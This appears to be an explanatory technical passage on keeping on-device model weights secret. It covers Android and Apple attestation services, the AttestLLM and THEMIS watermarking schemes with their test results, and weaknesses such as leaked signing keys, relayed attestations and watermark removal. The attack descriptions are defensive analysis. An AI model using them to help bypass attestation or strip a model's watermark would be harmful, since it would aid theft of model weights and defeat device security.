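A newer service is better suited to a model in a protected virtual machine. The Android Open Source Project's *VM Remote Attestation* mentions machine-learning models as a use for it. A trusted server, such as Google's, first checks a small intermediate virtual machine, which then checks the one that will run the model. The final certificate lists the hash and security version of each app and system component the virtual machine has loaded. Only that virtual machine has the matching private key. The service currently supports only Microdroid, Google's small version of Android for virtual machines, and phone makers can turn it off.

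Apple's App Attest service checks an individual app. According to Apple's *DCAppAttestService*, the app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and asks Apple to certify it. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists what the developer's server should then check, including the challenge, the app's identity and version, and whether it came from the App Store. The app can sign later requests with the same key. Each signature includes a counter that increases each time, so the server can reject a recorded request that someone sends again.

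| Service | What it attests | Where the decrypted model key would go |
|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | A key in secure hardware; the phone's boot state | The app's ordinary memory |
| Android virtual-machine attestation | The software inside the virtual machine and beneath it | The virtual machine's protected memory |
| Apple App Attest | Genuine Apple hardware; the app's identity and version | The app's ordinary memory |

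The last column follows from how the services work. App Attest's keys only sign data, for example, so the app would have to receive the model's key some other way and hold it in its own memory.

None of these services verifies that the weights stay secret after the server releases the key. Weights in ordinary memory remain exposed to anyone who later takes control of Android, and even a protected virtual machine doesn't stop an attacker with a probe. Measuring a phone's emissions doesn't change its software, so the phone would still pass every check.

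### Checking the model with AttestLLM

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stops any language model that doesn't carry the phone maker's watermark. It guards against a reseller who replaces the maker's model with one that is unsafe or works badly. This protects the maker's control over the device but doesn't hide the weights, which remain in the normal world.

The watermark is a secret string of bits, specific to the device, with an average of 20 bits per layer. To read a layer's bits, the system runs the layer on stored inputs from a set of secret texts and multiplies the output by a secret matrix P. To insert the bits, it adjusts P and the layer's weights to minimise

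| P · M′(x) − B | + α‖M′ − M‖²,

where x is the stored input, B is the layer's bits, M is the original layer and M′ is the marked one. The number α controls how strongly the method penalises changes to the weights.

Layers with larger peak outputs tend to matter more to the model's answers, so they receive fewer bits. For example, if two layers with peak outputs of 10 and 30 share 40 bits, the method assigns 30 bits to the first layer and 10 to the second.

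Rounding can erase a small change in a weight, so AttestLLM watermarks the model before and after quantisation. Before quantisation, it uses ordinary training. Afterwards, it shifts a random selection of weights one way and then the other, compares the results and moves the weights in the better direction.

Zhang and colleagues watermarked six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, in 4-bit and 8-bit versions, and recovered all the watermark bits from every one. Unmarked models matched 56–81% of the bits by chance, but none of their layers matched completely, so they all failed the check. Watermarking reduced average accuracy by 0.09% in the 4-bit versions and 0.15% in the 8-bit versions.

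The checks take place in a virtual machine protected by pKVM. After every 100 tokens, the system copies a few randomly chosen layers into the virtual machine and tests their marks. If a single bit is wrong, it stops the model and resets the device. Suppose the model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and each round checks k. The chance that the attacker escapes r rounds is

( C(L − t, k) / C(L, k) )ʳ,

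where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four altered layers out of 36 and four checked each time, the attacker escapes one round 61% of the time but ten rounds only 0.7% of the time. An attacker who altered just one layer would escape ten rounds 31% of the time. Small changes could therefore go unnoticed throughout a 1,000-token conversation, while a completely different model would almost certainly fail at once.

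The checks made each token take 8–9% longer and use about 7% more energy. Zhang and colleagues report that the best earlier protection adds 62 times as much delay and 30 times as much energy use, though the averages in their paper imply an energy ratio closer to 24. The earlier method runs the whole model inside the TEE in small pieces and doesn't use attestation. The user would receive tokens about five to seven times as fast with the checks as with that method.

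AttestLLM would compare less favourably with a faster TEE design. *TZ-LLM* slowed decoding less than AttestLLM does, though on a different board, and also kept the weights secret.

Zhang and colleagues discuss three kinds of attack but tested only model replacement, which they simulated by fine-tuning an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B. Four of its 32 layers failed the check when they changed those four, and every layer failed when they changed the whole model.

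Zhang and colleagues rely on arguments for the other two kinds of attack, forgery and substitution. To forge a mark, an attacker would need the encrypted bits and matrix. An attacker could also try to present the marked model for checking while running a different one. AttestLLM guards against this by monitoring which memory pages the running model uses, but it gets that information from the operating system, which Zhang and colleagues assume is trustworthy. The design therefore offers little protection against someone who controls Android.

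### Marking models in existing apps

A thief may encrypt a stolen model before putting it in a new app, and the owner could then test it only through its answers. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a watermark that can be checked this way. A secret pattern, such as a small square in the corner of an image, causes the marked model to give a chosen wrong label. The owner submits images with the pattern to the suspect app and counts how often that label appears. Huang and colleagues treat a rate above 40% as a match, a threshold they chose after testing 100 marked and 100 unmarked models.

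Many app developers don't know how to watermark a model, so Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that app stores could watermark the models in finished apps. The tool extracts a model, rebuilds it in an editable form using the published description of its file format, changes some weights and puts it back into the app.

Models in this format don't support ordinary training, so THEMIS calculates the new weights directly. Let T hold the inputs to the model's last layer for images with the secret pattern. The layer's scores for the possible labels are TW + b, where W is its weight matrix and b is a set of constants. THEMIS swaps the scores of the correct label and the chosen wrong one. If an image scored 5 for "dress" and 2 for "shirt", for example, the new scores would be 2 and 5. With S for the table of swapped scores, the new weights are

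W′ = T⁺(S − b),

where T⁺ is the pseudoinverse of T, which gives the closest fit when no exact solution exists.

Huang and colleagues used THEMIS to mark 327 of 403 Android apps, or 81%. They counted an app as a success if it still worked and responded to the pattern as intended. Most of the possible explanations for the failures concern the app rather than the mark, since some apps resisted repackaging and others used encryption that THEMIS couldn't undo. The 81% is therefore how often THEMIS could insert a mark, and it doesn't measure how often an owner could identify stolen copies.

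How well the watermark works depends on the available data. In tests on image classifiers, the pattern worked 93–99% of the time when the researchers had plenty of suitable images, and the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. When the tool had to create its own images, the pattern worked 80–90% of the time and accuracy fell by 4–13 percentage points.

This kind of watermark also adds a deliberate fault to the model. In one of the apps, which identifies skin cancer, different versions of the watermark caused melanoma to be labeled as other conditions, including an ordinary mole. Anyone who learned the pattern could cause the same error.

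Huang and colleagues also watermarked two small text classifiers, and the trigger worked about 91% of the time. They didn't test any models that write text. Zhang and colleagues cite similar watermarks for language models, in which a secret input changes the model's choice of words.

### Whether watermarks survive changes to the model

A thief could change a copied model to remove its watermark. AttestLLM and THEMIS provide evidence about different kinds of change.

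| Change | AttestLLM | THEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation after marking | 97.2% of bits survived, but 2 of 16 layers failed | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 84.8% of bits matched, but every layer failed | Not tested |
| Distillation | Not tested | Trigger still worked 83–94% of the time with the best marking method |

Zhang and colleagues got the quantisation result from a 4-bit version of Llama 3 1B that they had marked only before rounding. They didn't test requantisation, which converts an already quantised model to another format. Requantisation would round the weights again after all the marking was finished, so some layers would probably fail the watermark check. A phone that required a perfect match would reject the converted model, but the surviving bits might still be enough to identify its origin.

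After full fine-tuning, a marked copy of Llama 3 8B still matched 84.8% of the secret bits, compared with 67.7% for an unmarked version. The difference is about 110 of 640 bits, which is unlikely to be chance. However, the owner would need the suspect model's weights to make this comparison, and more extensive fine-tuning might erase more of the mark.

Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the watermark survives fine-tuning or pruning (removing less important weights) because the app's model file is read-only. This is a weak reason, since THEMIS itself makes such files editable. They propose restricting THEMIS to authorised app stores, but have also published its code. Citing earlier work, they argue that a thief who added a second watermark couldn't fully erase the first. They didn't test this either, and a second run of THEMIS could rewrite the same layer.

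In the distillation tests, the trigger's success rate was 93–99% in the marked models and 83–94% in surrogates trained on their answers. Even with two older marking methods, the rate stayed above 60%, over the 40% threshold. This is surprising, because a surrogate trained only on ordinary images would have no examples of the secret pattern. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the attackers' queries included the pattern.

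AttestLLM's mark is less likely to survive distillation because it depends on the outputs of individual layers. A surrogate may have a different number of layers, or layers of a different size, so the owner might not be able to apply the secret matrix.

### Stolen keys and relayed attestations

Attackers can forge attestations if they obtain a phone's signing key. Guardsquare's *Bypassing the Key Attestation API with Remote Devices* (2026) reports that some phone makers have leaked keys in their software updates, and that attackers can obtain others through flaws in TEEs. Guardsquare sells app protection, so it has an interest in emphasising the threat, but Google also acknowledges that keys leak.

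Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it. A bank can then reject the key the next time someone tries to use it, but revocation doesn't help once an attacker has used the key to obtain a model. Revocation can also harm innocent phone owners. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* warns that an exposed factory key could leave them unable to use services that rely on attestation.

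Google's longer-term solution is remote key provisioning, which replaces permanent factory keys with short-lived ones issued over the internet. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method, and Google can revoke a key for a single phone. Older phones with factory keys can't switch. A company could refuse to send its model to these phones, but it would lose their owners as customers.

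An attacker can also relay a server's challenge to a different phone and return that phone's genuine attestation. The server's checks pass because the challenge is fresh and the signature is valid. Le Guevel (2026) demonstrated such a relay on Android without attacking the secure hardware. An answer on Apple's developer forum, *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, describes a similar problem with Apple's service, in which one device produces attestations for illegitimate copies of an app on other devices.

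Encrypting the model's key for the attested virtual machine would defeat a simple relay. A modified phone could pass on another phone's certificate, but only the virtual machine on the other phone could decrypt the key. This protection is weaker when the key ends up in an ordinary app's memory, because someone who controls the app can copy it.

Services can also look for signs of relays. Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys each device has attested for their app over 30 days (*Secure your apps with App Attest*, 2026). A high count might mean that one device is serving many others. But developers can't detect fraud with certainty, according to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*.

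Remote provisioning doesn't help if a flaw lets an attacker alter the phone's startup software while the phone still reports that its bootloader is locked. According to Guardsquare, this is possible on several phones that already use remote provisioning. A server can reject flawed software versions only after someone has reported the flaws.

The server's checks can fail too. Black Hat announced a 2025 talk, *Breaking Chains*, on several certificate-checking flaws in an Android attestation system. Google warns that attackers can extend a genuine certificate chain with their own certificates, so a server must trust only the attestation data nearest the root. It recommends that developers use its tested library instead of writing their own checks.

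### Owners' control over their devices

Attestation can also prevent people from using their own phones as they choose. Guardsquare acknowledges that owners who unlock or root their phones don't necessarily intend harm, but a strict server would reject them along with attackers. It would also reject phones without Google's certification, even secure ones. Kicksecure's *Android Insecurity* objects more generally that locked phones prevent owners from inspecting the whole system for malware or hidden backdoors. Owners then have to trust the manufacturer, whose software could be misused.

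AttestLLM would restrict owners even more directly. It can't distinguish a reseller who installs an unsafe model from an owner who installs one they prefer, and would reset the phone in either case. Zhang and colleagues also designed it to block LoRA adapters.

A company that only wants to protect its own weights doesn't need such broad control. It could require attestation before releasing its model to a protected virtual machine, and leave phone owners free to run any other model in Android. Even then, owners who have replaced their phone's system software might be unable to use the company's model, because Android's certificate marks a virtual machine as secure only if every stage of startup was in normal mode.
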